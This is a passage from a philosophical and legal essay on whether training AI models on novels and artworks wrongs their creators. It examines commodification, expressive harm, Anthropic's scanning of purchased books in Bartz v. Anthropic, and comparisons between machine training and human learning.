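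The wrong may also lie in damage to a practice that writers and readers share. Radin discusses a "domino theory", which holds that once a good is sold to some people, no one can go on valuing it in another way. Sandel supports a similar claim with examples such as Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they took the fine for a fee. But they may instead have inferred from the small fine that lateness did not matter much. Radin thinks the domino theory needs testing case by case, and Arrow found it empirically unclear how market talk affects behaviour. Music offers some evidence against the theory, since people still love particular songs despite the compulsory licence for cover versions.

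Wefing expects AI to damage the practice in a different way. Markets will judge human and machine work by the same measures, such as cost and productivity, and writers will start to see their struggles as defects, though struggling is part of expressing oneself. This seems plausible, but the damage would come from what the machine produces and how people use it, regardless of which books it was trained on.

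If training licences do harm the practice, the novelist in case D may be helping to build something that damages other writers, though one novel adds very little to the damage. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) makes the economic version of this point in its title. Her position is like that of a citizen who sells her vote. The citizen takes part in a wrong to her fellow citizens, whose elections are worth less as a result, but she is not a victim of the sale. This comparison is the best way to make sense of the claim that a willing, well-paid creator was party to a wrong. It implies, however, that other people have a complaint against her and the developer, not that she has a complaint herself.

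Forbidding such sales would also do harm. Radin describes a "double bind" in which permitting the sale of something personal may degrade the people who sell it, while banning the sale takes money from those who need it most. Writers with other income could welcome a ban without losing money they need. As a compromise on prostitution, Radin proposed decriminalising the sale of sex but prohibiting pimping and recruitment. A similar rule for books might let authors license their own work but stop publishers from selling training rights in bulk.

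Opponents of commodification also cannot simply demand that developers license everything, because a new right to charge for training would extend the market to one more use of books. In her 2002 essay, Radin criticised the argument that copying should never count as fair use when the owner could have sold a licence. An American court had used similar reasoning against researchers who copied journal articles for their own files. Radin feared that charging for every use would close off the common culture that people need to think and argue.

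### Whether the fault lies in the sale or in the use

In case E, the novelist lets a university group use her book for free. If case D was wrong because of the sale, case E is not wrong. But if case D was wrong because it used a novel as interchangeable raw material, case E is wrong for the same reason, since the university's engineers turn the book into the same sequence of tokens.

Agmon gives the example of a woman called Amanda, who carries a child for a couple out of kindness in a country that bans payment for surrogacy. The couple treat her throughout as an instrument, so they objectify her without buying anything from her. The example shows that a use can be wrong even when nothing is sold. Anderson likewise accepts that people can treat a good as a commodity without trading it. Agmon's example helps less with the novel, because Amanda is a person and the couple owe her respect directly.

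The reply to the objection that art has always been sold also suggests that any wrong lies in the use. According to that reply, there is nothing wrong with paying for a novel in a shop, and the difference lies in what the buyer does with the book. Anyone who relies on this reply to condemn case D has to object to the use rather than the fee, and therefore has to condemn case E as well. Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, who defend markets, would agree that the two cases should be judged alike, since they argue in *Markets without Limits* that whatever you may do for free you may do for money.

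But condemning the use seems to go too far, because it would also condemn a scholar who counts the apologies in novels. Objecting only to using novels as raw material for more novels would spare her, but then commodification would no longer explain why the use is wrong.

Hyde's book suggests looking instead at what happens to the gains. He describes the Uduk, a people of north-east Africa, among whom a clan that receives goats as a gift is supposed to eat them. If it keeps them to breed, its neighbours complain that it is growing rich at someone else's expense. Novels differ from these gifts because most readers pay for them. But if Hyde is right that an author gives her readers more than they buy, a developer in case A has taken part of a gift and used it for private profit. The university group shares its gains, as does the scholar who publishes her counts, which would explain why both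 seem innocent.

Hyde's rule is easy to satisfy in ways a novelist might hate. A company could take her book without asking and release the model for free, and it would keep the gift moving while competing with her for readers. The rule also gives little reason to object to case D, because she sold the developer a licence, and someone who buys goats may breed from them. Anyone who still thinks the deal is wrong has to argue that owners may not hand over novels for this purpose, any more than they may hand over votes. Since that ban covers giving a vote away as well as selling it, they would also have to stop the novelist from helping the university.

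## Whether what a use expresses can make it wrong

When a cook gives a friend dinner and he scrapes it into the dog's bowl, she had already given the food away, so her complaint is about the attitude he showed toward her effort. Many creators seem to feel something similar about training. Whether their complaint is justified depends on whether an act can be wrong because of what it expresses, which philosophers have debated mostly in connection with markets.

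### How an act expresses an attitude

Richard Pildes and Richard Niemi used the term "expressive harm" in a 1993 article on oddly shaped election districts. The U.S. Supreme Court had just let voters challenge a district that legislators seemed to have drawn by race. The voters objected to what the map implied and did not claim that it weakened their votes.

Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), give the standard definition of expressive harm. A person suffers it when someone treats her according to a principle that expresses a negative or inappropriate attitude towards her. Suppose your neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn. The litter is ugly and you have to pick it up, but the same would be true if the wind had knocked over their bin and blown the bottles there. The expressive harm lies in your neighbours' disregard for you. Despite its name, it is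 closer to a wrong than to a harm, because you are no worse off than if the wind had done it.

Anderson and Pildes deny that the actor's intention determines which attitude an act expresses. In their example, a white man arrives at a hotel and drops his car keys into the hands of a black man in a business suit, assuming he is the valet. The white man means no offence, but he still insults the other man.

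The recipient's feelings do not settle the matter either, since people can take offence where there was no insult. Even a whole society can misunderstand an act. American businessmen used to compliment their female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this respectful. Anderson and Pildes think it was insulting even before most people realised it, because men did not treat one another that way at work. On their account, the public meaning of an act is the interpretation that makes sense of it in light of the community's history and other practices. People must be able to recognise this meaning, even if they have not yet done so.

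To find the attitude in an act, they look at the principle behind it, meaning what the person treated as a good enough reason for acting that way. It is considerate for a man to stay away from his mother in hospital because he has a contagious illness, but callous to stay away to spare himself unpleasantness. He may turn off the television to avoid unpleasantness without doing anything wrong, so the fault lies in treating his own comfort as reason enough to leave his mother on her own.

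This is the most useful of the three tests for judging AI training. A developer rarely has any intention towards a particular novelist and may never have heard of her. The public meaning of training is unsettled because the practice is new. But it usually makes sense to ask what the developer treated as a good enough reason for using her book without seeking her permission.

A developer's use of a novelist's work can express an attitude toward her even if the developer sent her no message. Anderson and Pildes distinguish expressing an attitude from communicating it, which requires intending that somebody recognise it. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to get away with the theft, though she doesn't want to communicate it. If your neighbours dumped the bottles on your lawn as a declaration of enmity, they would be communicating with you, and that would be worse than carelessness.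 Training rarely communicates anything to novelists in this way. Most of those whose work is in a training set find out by accident, if at all, so a complaint about what the training expressed can't depend on the developer having sent a message.

Some people doubt that a company can have attitudes at all. Anderson and Pildes reply with the example of a block association whose members all dislike one resident. If they commit as a group to ignoring personal dislikes and invite him to the street party, the association is friendly to him even though none of its members is. Similarly, a company full of people who love novels could act with indifference towards novelists.

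### Brennan and Jaworski on the meaning of a sale

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski made the best-known case against complaints of this sort in a 2015 article, which Brennan summarises in *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. They reject the semiotic objection, which holds that buying and selling something is wrong because of what the sale communicates, even if nothing else is wrong with it. They find three versions. Critics may claim that a sale shows the buyer and seller value the thing only as a means, that it signals disrespect whatever they privately think, or that bringing money into a relationship makes it cold.

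Brennan and Jaworski argue that the meaning of a sale depends on local convention. Many Europeans would think that a man who gave his wife money after sex was treating her as a prostitute. Among the Merina of Madagascar, husbands are expected to do so, and a husband who fails to pay shows disrespect. Conventions can also do harm. People who thought that anaesthesia showed contempt for God's will suffered needlessly, and people who thought that life insurance meant profiting from death left their orphans dependent on charity. So if nothing is wrong with a sale except what it means to people, and the sale would do a lot of good, Brennan and Jaworski think that people should change the meaning and keep the sale. If the meaning will not change, they think individuals are justified in going ahead anyway, even though they will express disrespect.

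Brennan and Jaworski apply this to selling kidneys. Even if a market saved many thousands of lives and exploited nobody, some people would still feel that it degraded the human body. Brennan and Jaworski reply that the fault would then lie in the code by which people interpret the sale as degrading.

As Rondel (2021) describes it in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, their rule that whatever you may do for free you may do for money covers only things that do not belong to someone else, and it allows exceptions in special circumstances. Anyone who disagrees must find something that people may give away but not sell, where the selling itself creates the wrong. The rule treats cases D and E alike, which seems right, but it does not excuse the developer in cases A and B, who took the book before anyone had given or sold it anything.

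A developer could try to extend the argument from selling to taking. It might say that using a work without asking looks contemptuous only by convention, and that conventions vary. Folk singers have long borrowed one another's tunes without giving offence, and cooks borrow recipes. The developer might conclude that, since asking every author is expensive and AI models are useful, authors should stop regarding training without permission as a slight.

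Brennan and Jaworski's argument applies only when nothing else is wrong, but the novelist says that something else is wrong, because the developer needed her permission. The fact that meanings can change doesn't settle whether she is right. A convention also still matters while it lasts, even if it could have been different. Insulting words get their meaning by convention, and someone who knows such a word and uses it still insults people.

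The stakes are different too. Keeping the taboo on selling kidneys might lead to deaths. A convention of asking authors would do less harm, though it would take developers time and money and perhaps leave them with less capable models. Rondel adds that Brennan and Jaworski's test could also count against markets. If treating unlicensed training as normal did more harm than good, their reasoning would oblige people to start seeing such training as an insult.

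### Replies that depend on someone noticing

Philosophers have answered Brennan and Jaworski in several ways. Jonker (2026), *A Dilemma for Expressive Arguments Against Markets*, is a good guide to which answers succeed, because Jonker thinks the word "meaning" has misled both sides. Smoke on the horizon can mean fire, because fire causes smoke, or war, if people have agreed to use it as a signal. Jonker calls the first indicating and the second representing, and argues that critics of a market have to choose between them.

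If the critics think that buying something is evidence of a bad attitude, their objection is to the attitude. They then need evidence that buyers usually have it and that it could not be changed without ending the market. If the critics think that buying symbolizes a bad attitude, they are relying on a convention, and Brennan and Jaworski can reply that people should change it. Either way, the objection depends on facts about particular buyers or a particular society, so reflection on markets alone cannot establish it.

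Anthony Booth tried to find a meaning in market exchange that no society could change. As Jonker (2019) explains in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of "Meaning"*, Booth thinks that anyone who accepts a market price for a thing signals that it can be compared with money. On his view, a seller who believes otherwise is acting against her beliefs and being inauthentic. Jonker replies that she has accepted only the terms of the deal. She can sell because it is her best option and still believe that what she sold cannot be compared with money.

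Jonker's answer seems right about the novelist in case D. Even if Booth were right, the lapse would be in her own integrity, and she could hardly complain to the developer about that. In case C she has accepted no price at all. Booth also has a political version of the argument, in which a community signals acceptance of a market that it does not collectively believe in. That might give citizens a reason to regret a compulsory licence, but novelists would have no more reason than anyone else.

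In *Markets, Interpersonal Practices, and Signal Distortion* (2019), Barry Maguire and Brookes Brown argue that practices of caring, esteem and testimony depend on behaviour that shows what people really think, and that payment makes that behaviour harder to read. If a rich man's daughter pays people to attend his funeral, nobody can tell which of the mourners are grieving. Jonker thinks customs might adapt. For example, families might turn to independent funeral hosts who could show that they had no reason to pay anyone to come.

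Training itself distorts few signals, because nobody treats a book's presence in a dataset as a sign of what its author feels. Her agreement to the use is more likely to be taken as one. When the novelist in case E lets a university use her book for nothing, readers can reasonably suppose that she approves of the project. When the novelist in case D accepts a fee, readers cannot tell whether she approves or needed the money, but she can tell them. Generated writing may blur signals far more, since a letter of condolence is weaker evidence of the sender's care if a machine wrote it. A model trained only on the work of willing authors would have the same effect, so this is not an objection to using anyone's book.

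David Dick thinks the strongest objections to the message a market sends are impure ones. In *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets*, he calls an objection impure if the message causes, constitutes or involves a wrong that is not a matter of meaning. Suppose a famous company openly trains on novels without asking. Other companies may conclude that they don't need to ask authors either, and the next novelist who wants a fee will find nobody willing to discuss one. She can complain that she lost bargaining power because of the message. The objection fails if the company keeps its training secret, because other companies learn nothing from it.

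Koplin (2018), in *Commodification and Human Interests*, doubts that critics of markets ever relied only on claims about what markets express. Sandel, for example, worries that selling blood would displace a practice of giving that builds solidarity among strangers. If Koplin is right, Brennan and Jaworski refuted a view that almost nobody held. Creators' objections could also rest on more than what training expresses. An illustrator who calls training an insult may be using the word for several complaints, of which the insult is the least important.

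### Replies that do not

Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, concedes that conventional symbols carry little moral weight, but argues that many objections to markets do not depend on them. If his father bakes him a pie and he treats it as a gift, he will think he has a reason to say thank you. His thanks show how he regards the pie, but they do not symbolise anything. In the same way, treating something as merchandise can reflect the wrong attitude towards it, whether or not anyone interprets the act, and a change of convention would not excuse it. A cruel joke about your mother would be disrespectful even in a society that admired such jokes as a sign of strength. Brennan and Jaworski reply that Layman does not develop the idea clearly.

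This idea fits training better than any that depends on symbols. Anthropic's engineers varied the number and choice of books in what they called a "data mix" and watched how the results changed. We can ask whether that is a fitting stance to take towards a novel, even if the engineers never tell anyone about it. But Layman leaves open which stances are unfitting, and a bad stance towards a book need not wrong its author, just as the millionaire with the damp patch did not wrong his painter. If the stance does concern her, it is most likely because nobody considered her wishes, which is disrespectful only if someone should have. For example, it is no slight to an author to decide where to shelve her book without considering her wishes.

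Rondel thinks that Brennan and Jaworski looked for meaning in money and markets when they should have looked at the goods being sold. Saying that money and markets have no essential meaning establishes little, because the same is true of lotteries. It would still be absurd to allocate sexual partners by lottery, and the reason has to do with sex. So people have to ask what a good means before they ask whether it should be for sale. Some goods lose their meaning when they are sold. A Nobel Prize recognises achievement, and if the committee sold it, the buyer would get something else.

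A novel differs from a Nobel Prize in this respect, since a licence to train on it leaves the text unchanged. Rondel's other distinction, between incidental and pervasive markets, is more helpful here. A garage sale is incidental, while a market is pervasive when laws and institutions organise how a whole society distributes some good. Rondel says critics of markets mostly object to pervasive ones. One novelist's licence is harmless by that standard, and the worry would be about a future in which publishers commissioned fiction mainly as training material. That may be a reason to shape the industry differently, but it does not show that anybody has wronged the novelist in case D.

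Sparks argues in *Can't Buy Me Love* that a purchase always expresses a preference, whatever the local conventions are. Some goods can only be given. Brennan and Jaworski once sold places in the acknowledgements of a book, and Sparks did not want one, because a real acknowledgement is a response to real help. Gratitude and admiration depend on the reasons behind them, so the paid versions are only substitutes. Someone who regularly buys the substitute when he could have sought the real thing shows how little he values it.

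Unlike admiration, permission is still real when it is given only for money. A novelist who agrees to training only because of the fee has still agreed, so the developer in case D has real permission. But the reasoning can be adapted to cases A and B, where the developer could have obtained the book with or without her permission. Sparks says that a choice reveals an attitude towards the alternative only if the two are similar and the alternative was available and not too burdensome. When those conditions hold, a developer that goes ahead without asking shows that it puts little value on her agreement.

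Sparks also answers the objection that such a choice matters only if it does damage. If he casually tosses a bowling ball out of a fourth-floor window and hits nobody, he has still shown the wrong attitude to the people below. Similarly, a novelist who would have agreed to the training can object that the developer did not know this or try to find out.

Jonker would say that a choice of this kind merely indicates an attitude, and that any objection should be to the attitude. This reply is a problem for someone who condemns a whole kind of market without evidence, but not for the novelist, who objects to one developer's decision. Jonker allows that expressive objections to particular acts and agents may succeed, and gives discrimination as a likely example.

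### What Anthropic expressed by cutting up books

Anthropic's book-scanning is a useful test case because the company paid for the copies and kept the project quiet. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how it began in its June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In February 2024, the company hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to get hold of "all the books in the world". He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences for training. The judge thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept talking, as another large technology company soon did with one publisher. But Turvey let the conversations lapse, and his team bought print copies in bulk from distributors and retailers.

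The books that contractors cut up, scanned and threw away included all nine by the three authors who sued. The judge held that the scanning was lawful because the company owned each copy, could do as it liked with it, and had replaced it with a single digital copy that took up less space and was easier to search.

Anthropic's scanning, if anything, expressed admiration for the prose, though people who hear about it often react to the destruction and think of book burning. Someone who burns books in a public square wants other people to watch and wants to be rid of what the books say, whereas Anthropic destroyed the paper and kept the words. It had come to value books like these for their "good writing", the kind that "an editor would approve of". Libraries have also cut up old volumes to microfilm them, and though many readers deplored this, few took it as an insult to the authors.

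The company didn't mean to tell anyone anything, either. Literary Hub's *Anthropic Didn't Want Us to Know That They Were Destroying Millions of Books* quotes a line that the Washington Post found in an unsealed planning document: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The scanning, called Project Panama, made some of the staff uneasy. In Futurism, Frank Landymore infers that the company knew how bad it would look. That seems fair, but a company can expect criticism it doesn't deserve, and companies also hide plans from competitors. The secrecy does rule out a communicative harm. Like the shoplifter, the company may have expressed something it did not want to communicate.

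The company's own reason for not asking is more revealing. According to the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier written of wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", and the judge cites this as the reason the company took books from pirate sites when it could have bought them. Turvey's task was again to avoid as much of the slog as possible. The company paid many millions of dollars to buy books legally instead of pirating them, but its reason for not seeking licences stayed much the same.

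Many of the books were second-hand, and an author earns nothing when a shop resells a used copy. Even when a copy was new, the royalty was for the copy and not for training. So the purchases cannot have expressed much regard for authors, because they were transactions with booksellers.

By Anderson and Pildes's test, then, the company treated its own convenience as a good enough reason to use the books without asking their writers. The comparison with the son who stays away from the hospital works only if the company owed the writers a request, as the son owes his mother a visit. Someone who buys a used paperback and cuts it up for a collage also acts for his own convenience without asking, but he treats nobody badly.

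The company's reasoning can be read sympathetically. Licensing would have meant dealing with a great many authors and publishers. The company thought that it did not legally need permission to train, and the judge agreed. If the company also reasonably thought that it did not *morally* need permission, it showed no more contempt for Bartz than a scholar who counts the apologies in her novels. If it suspected that it did but found asking too tedious, it treated her as someone whose say did not matter. The documents show that the company disliked the slog of licensing, but not what it thought it owed her.

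Cutting up the books makes no difference to Bartz's complaint, which would be just as strong or as weak if the contractors had used a gentler scanner and given the books to a school afterwards. If the company had asked her and then shredded ten thousand copies, she would have had nothing to object to, except perhaps the waste.

### Whether the slight depends on something else

That result suggests a general test, in which we change the developer's attitude and keep everything else the same. Suppose the developer in case D privately thinks novels are a waste of time and calls them "content" in meetings. He asks the novelist politely, explains what he wants, pays her well and keeps to the agreement. His contempt is unattractive, but it is hard to see what she could demand of him. If he sneered at her novel to her face, he would owe her an apology for the sneer, but not for the training.

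Suppose the developer in case A adores her novels. He is sure she would be thrilled to take part, so he does not ask, but she would have refused. If training on her book needed her permission, she still has a complaint, even though his use expressed mostly affection. A singer would likewise have a complaint against a fan who borrowed her coat from her dressing room because he loved her.

So expression seems neither necessary nor sufficient for the wrong. Jonker makes a similar point about the claim that failing to recognise someone as an equal insults her. He argues that the basic wrong is treating her as less than an equal, and that it is unclear what appealing to the meaning of the act adds.

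One answer is that what a use expresses can make a wrong more serious. In criminal law and in ordinary life, people distinguish between someone who breaks a promise because he forgot and someone who breaks it because he could not be bothered. Both wrong the person they promised, but the second does something worse. The novelist can reasonably feel more resentment toward a developer who knew she would object than toward one who never thought about it.

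It also helps explain why paying people afterwards may not resolve their complaint. Anderson and Pildes observe that token compensation sometimes makes wealthy landowners more willing to accept the redistribution of their land, apparently because it recognises that the state has wronged them. American courts likewise award nominal damages, often one dollar, to people whose constitutional rights were violated without any provable loss, and these awards are worth having despite their negligible financial value.

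Jonker's account of apologies supports the same conclusion. Besides indication and representation, he identifies a kind of meaning he calls performance. Someone who apologises commits himself to feeling remorse, and people can hold him to it even if he feels none. Thanking and promising work similarly. Jonker thinks every sale includes such commitments, because buyer and seller each undertake to respect the other's claim to what changes hands. That would make the licence in case D an act of recognition, the opposite of what critics of markets tend to fear. In case B, a cheque that arrives with no admission commits the developer to nothing about the past, so it falls short of redress.

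The same is true of pay as of permission. A novelist offered $50 by a company worth billions may feel insulted. The insult seems real, but it depends on the offer being unfair. If a student society with no money offered her the same $50, she would probably be touched.

A defender of expressive wrongs can also argue that conventions about respect can help to create duties. Where custom requires guests to take off their shoes, a visitor who knows this and keeps his on wrongs his host, even if they are clean. Perhaps asking before training could become a custom of this kind. The duty to ask would then exist partly because people read a failure to ask as contempt, and the expressive wrong would no longer depend on creators already having a claim to be asked.

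Many duties of courtesy may arise from custom in this way, but no such custom yet covers training. Authors cannot create one just by wanting it, any more than they can forbid hostile reviews. Developers have not accepted one either, since some have signed licences with publishers while others have scraped whatever they could reach. If licensing became the normal way to get books, a developer that skipped it would be snubbing authors in a way that Anthropic in 2024 arguably was not. It would then be fair to ask Brennan and Jaworski's question about the custom, and someone would have to show that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

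## Whether machine training differs morally from human learning

A young writer who admires Ottessa Moshfegh reads all her novels, works out how the sentences get their effect and starts writing sentences like them. She doesn't ask Moshfegh's permission, and few people think she should. If a developer trains a model on the same novels without asking, the model may also be able to write a little like Moshfegh. Anyone who says the developer wronged Moshfegh has to explain why the young writer did not.

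On the economic view, the moral difference can be that the model costs Moshfegh more than a writer influenced by her would. The views based on consent, speech or commodification need some other difference, or they imply that the ordinary influence of one writer on another is also wrong. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, calls this the central challenge for anyone who wants creators to have a right against training.

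### Shoemaker on what copyright is for

Bozenhard takes the point about human influence from the philosopher Eric Shoemaker, who develops it in *Is AI Art Theft?* (2024). Shoemaker imagines an illustrator called David Davidson, who makes a modest living from commissions until his fans find that Midjourney can produce pictures in his style. Davidson complains that he is losing customers, that the developer profits from a style he spent years building, and that he no longer controls what people use the style for, which now includes posters for causes he hates.

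Shoemaker thinks the loss of customers is serious but no different from what weavers suffered when power looms arrived. Each of the other two complaints seems to fit one account of why copyright exists.

The Anglo-American account treats copyright as an incentive to make useful works, so it seems to support Davidson's complaint that developers profit from his effort without paying. But he is asking for control over every profitable use of his pictures, which is closer to what a patent gives an inventor. Anyone who draws a picture gets a copyright in it, while a patent requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious, and only about 56 per cent of American patent applications succeeded between 1996 and 2005. If copyrights were as strong as patents, illustrators would need a licence from everyone whose pictures they had learned from, and Shoemaker expects that struggling artists would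 pay more in fees than they collected.

The French-Kantian account builds on Kant's idea that nobody else may speak for an author. Davidson's complaint about control seems to fit this account. But training addresses nobody, a point that also applies to Drassinower's theory, and someone who makes a new picture in Davidson's style doesn't speak in his name unless they pass it off as his. If imitating a style wrongs the person who invented it, human imitators do wrong too.

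Shoemaker considers a law that would forbid training but leave human learners alone, and finds it ad hoc because the only reason for it would be to shield one profession from a new technology. A broader rule would be worse. *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (giovanh, 2025) describes a "learning right" under which people could look at a work but not use it in any process that leads to new work. As worded, that would restrict the young writer as well as the developer.

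Shoemaker relies on the claim that image generators contain no copies of the works they were trained on. He compares them to a visitor who fills a notebook with the heights, materials and curves of the sculptures in the Louvre and sells it to a friend who sculpts. The comparison fits an obscure novel well but fits the first Harry Potter book badly, since researchers recovered nearly all of that book from one of Meta's models. Shoemaker is asking what copyright should forbid, so someone could accept all of this and still think that developers had a moral duty to ask permission. They would need to explain why that duty binds developers and not young writers.

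### The word "learning" in court

In the Bartz case, the authors were the first to compare training to human learning, and *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (Smit, 2026) describes how the comparison hurt their case. Their lawyers argued that training Claude was like training any person to read and write, so authors should be able to forbid it. Judge Alsup replied that authors cannot exclude anyone from "training or learning as such", and that charging people each time they recalled a book would be "unthinkable". When the authors said that Claude would flood the market, he answered that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well".

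Smit reduces the reasoning to two premises: learning is free, and training is learning, so training is free. Smit regards the second premise as a metaphor that the judge took literally and then applied in reverse, so that charging developers for training seemed to mean charging children for learning. Politicians and lobbyists also describe training as learning. Donald Trump said in July 2025 that AI had to be able to learn from an article without contract negotiations. Onward's *Permission to Learn*, a British think-tank report with the same title as Gans's plan, describes training as a "learning process" that does not replace the original works.

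Two days after the Bartz order, Judge Vincent Chhabria of the same U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the schoolchildren comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He held that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time. The plaintiffs still lost on this point because they had not proved harm to their market. In June 2026 they were seeking leave to appeal, which Meta opposed in its *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Certify Partial Summary Judgment Order* (2026).

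Law professors who supported the authors in *Kadrey* also compared training to human learning, but to argue against fair use. They said human learning has never been enough to make copying fair use, so if training is the same as human learning, it isn't fair use either. Chhabria rejected that argument too. A lawyer can use the comparison for either side, by pointing out that nobody pays to remember a book or that most people pay to get one.

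Smit goes slightly too far in treating the metaphor as fatal to Alsup's argument. Alsup only had to believe that Claude's learning is like a child's in whatever makes human learning free, not that the two learn in the same way. Smit accepts in a footnote that Alsup may have meant this, but complains that he did not explain it.

One possible reason people are free to learn from creative work is that picking up patterns from a work takes nothing that belongs to its author. If so, developers are free to train on it too. Another possible reason is that learning matters so much to the learner that nobody may restrict it. This reason doesn't obviously cover machines because, as Brauneis points out, teaching a computer does the computer no good.

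### McIntyre's two arguments

The philosopher James McIntyre starts from something like the second answer in "The Right to Restrict AI Training" (2026), which Bozenhard sets out and criticises. McIntyre defines learning as extracting patterns from information, whoever or whatever does it. He sees no clear difference in how people and machines learn that ought to matter morally. His first argument looks instead at the rights of the learner:

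1. Creators have a broad right over their works, more like a patent than a copyright, which lets them block other people from learning from a work.
2. People have a right to freedom of thought, and when a person learns, this typically outweighs the creator's right.
3. AI models have no moral status, so they have no freedom of thought.
4. Nothing therefore outweighs the creator's right when a developer trains a model, and the developer needs permission.

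This answers Shoemaker's charge that a rule against machine training but not human learning would be ad hoc. Creators have the same right against everyone, but only people have a competing claim. In *Borrowed Plumes*, Westkamp (2025) similarly argues that the freedoms of expression and art behind European copyright law's exceptions for caricature, parody and pastiche do not transfer to AI.

McIntyre himself ends up doubting step 1 because, given the nature of authorship, he is sceptical that creators have so extensive a right. Another reason to doubt it is that someone who justifiably overrides a right usually still owes the right's holder something. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a cabin and burn the chairs to keep warm, but he should pay for them. If learning from a novel were a justified intrusion of this kind, every novelist would owe something to every writer she had learned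 from, and hardly anyone thinks so. It is more natural to say that Hemingway never had a claim over other people's short sentences, in which case a developer does not violate such a claim either.

McIntyre prefers his second argument, which doesn't depend on the broad right. A gallery may let visitors look at its paintings and still forbid photography. Its ownership of the room is enough to justify the ban, so it doesn't have to show that a photograph is morally worse than a good memory. In the same way, the owner of a website may welcome human readers and bar the crawlers that collect training material. The argument therefore doesn't restrict human learning.

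Many website owners have chosen to bar the use of their pages for AI training. Open Future's *AI and Creative Labor* describes a study of C4, a large training dataset of web pages. More than 28 per cent of C4's most important and actively maintained sources now bar such use completely in their robots.txt files, up from almost none a year earlier.

Bozenhard objects that the argument protects website owners but not the people whose work appears on their sites. McIntyre replies that creators can sometimes negotiate with owners, and may have real leverage. Bozenhard thinks this is true of only a few famous artists. Most artists depend on galleries and platforms for buyers and reputation, and a platform can change its rules or use the work itself. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. In those countries,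 an illustrator who finds her customers on Instagram must either give up that visibility or let Meta train on her work.

Novelists get even less from the argument, because they can't set conditions on access to a printed book once it is sold. A gallery can stop a visitor from photographing a painting on its wall, but it can't stop him from scanning a postcard of the painting that he bought in the shop. Anthropic likewise bought the printed books it scanned. The nearest thing novelists have to the gallery's rule is a printed notice against AI training. *Don't train your model on my novel* reports such notices in a sizeable minority of recent books, across many genres and in both self-published and traditionally published work. The notices probably have no legal force, but they show what writers want and may help them act together.

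The illustrator who runs her own website does gain a real right to refuse, at least until someone reposts her pictures elsewhere.

### Bozenhard on answering for one's influences

Bozenhard thinks that McIntyre gave up too early on finding a difference in the learning itself. People answer for how they use other people's work, and models cannot. This "inspirational responsibility", as Bozenhard calls it, has a moral side, about credit and respect for other creators, and an aesthetic side, about whether the borrowing produced anything worthwhile. We blame plagiarists, and we praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer in *Ulysses*. We might even ask someone why she is reading a book of misogynistic jokes, but it makes no sense to ask a model why it extracted a pattern. Bozenhard argues that creative life depends on people answering to one another in this way, and that this justifies restricting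 machine training without restricting human learning.

This difference in responsibility is real, but it doesn't explain why people may learn from creative work without permission. A four-year-old isn't responsible for what she learns from picture books and songs, yet nobody thinks she needs permission to learn from them. McIntyre's appeal to freedom of thought explains her case better, because she has a mind of her own to protect. Nor does a lack of responsibility make a use wrong. The scholar's program that counts apologies in novels can't justify itself, but the scholar can justify using it, and that seems to be enough to make the use acceptable.

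Developers are answerable too. Engineers at Anthropic, not Claude, chose *The Lost Night*, executives decided that licensing was too much trouble, and a court could read their emails and ask them why. Bozenhard raises this reply in an aside and answers that responsibility might then be spread so widely that there would be too much of it. That may be true of a single paragraph of output, whose sources nobody can trace, but it poorly describes the decision to train, which a small number of people make for reasons they often write down. A young writer may be harder to question than they are, since she may not know where her sentences came from.

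The novelist's complaint depends on the developer being morally responsible for what it does. If lightning burned her manuscript, she would lose something, but nobody would have wronged her.

Bozenhard's idea is more useful for asking whether developers credited the authors they learned from and whether they considered those authors' interests at all. It also points to a problem that developers can't easily fix, which is that someone who prompts a chatbot for a story cannot thank Moshfegh for a rhythm he doesn't know is hers. But the same problem exists in cases D and E, where every author agreed, so one novelist's permission does not solve it. If the problem justifies restricting anything, it justifies restricting training in general, for the sake of creative life as a whole. Bozenhard leaves open what kind of property right could follow.

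### Scale, copying and ownership

Most people who reject the schoolchildren comparison point to scale. Brauneis calculates that someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words, roughly what GPT-4 reportedly trained on in three months. The Copyright Alliance, which speaks for rights holders, calls Alsup's analogy absurd in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* because of the speed, scale and memorising power of generative AI. Pasquale and colleagues justify their learnright partly by how much information these systems can process.

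Scale can change the moral character of an act. A neighbour who sees you leave your house does nothing wrong, but you have a complaint if he films every departure for ten years, even though no single frame shows more than he could have seen from his window. His film gathers a great deal about one person, whereas ordinary training takes a little from each of millions. An individual author has this kind of complaint about scale only when a developer concentrates on her, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon did when they fine-tuned models on one author's books. A human imitator may also study everything Moshfegh wrote, but he can write only so many novels.

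The scale of ordinary training threatens a profession. Shoemaker compares human artists to native plants, which grow in soil that earlier plants made and leave more soil behind them. He compares image generators to an invasive species that grows in the same soil and crowds out everything else. In response, he recommends far more public money for the arts, and he doubts that stronger copyright would help.

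A more precise difference is that a developer has to copy a novel to train on it, whereas a person can just read it. Brauneis notes that an American student who wants to keep a library's novel at home for study may not photocopy the whole book, even if he truthfully promises never to imitate it. One defender of AI training claimed that reporters at the New York Times never paid Hemingway's estate for learning to write short sentences. Brauneis thinks that is almost certainly false, because some of them must have bought a Hemingway novel. American households own about 14 billion books, the vast majority of them bought lawfully.

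Brauneis explains that copyright law restricts copying more than watching or listening because people forget most of what they see and hear. If everyone could recall a page perfectly after one glance, showing someone a book would be as good as giving it to them. A developer that keeps exact copies and processes each one with perfect consistency is not in the same position as an ordinary reader.

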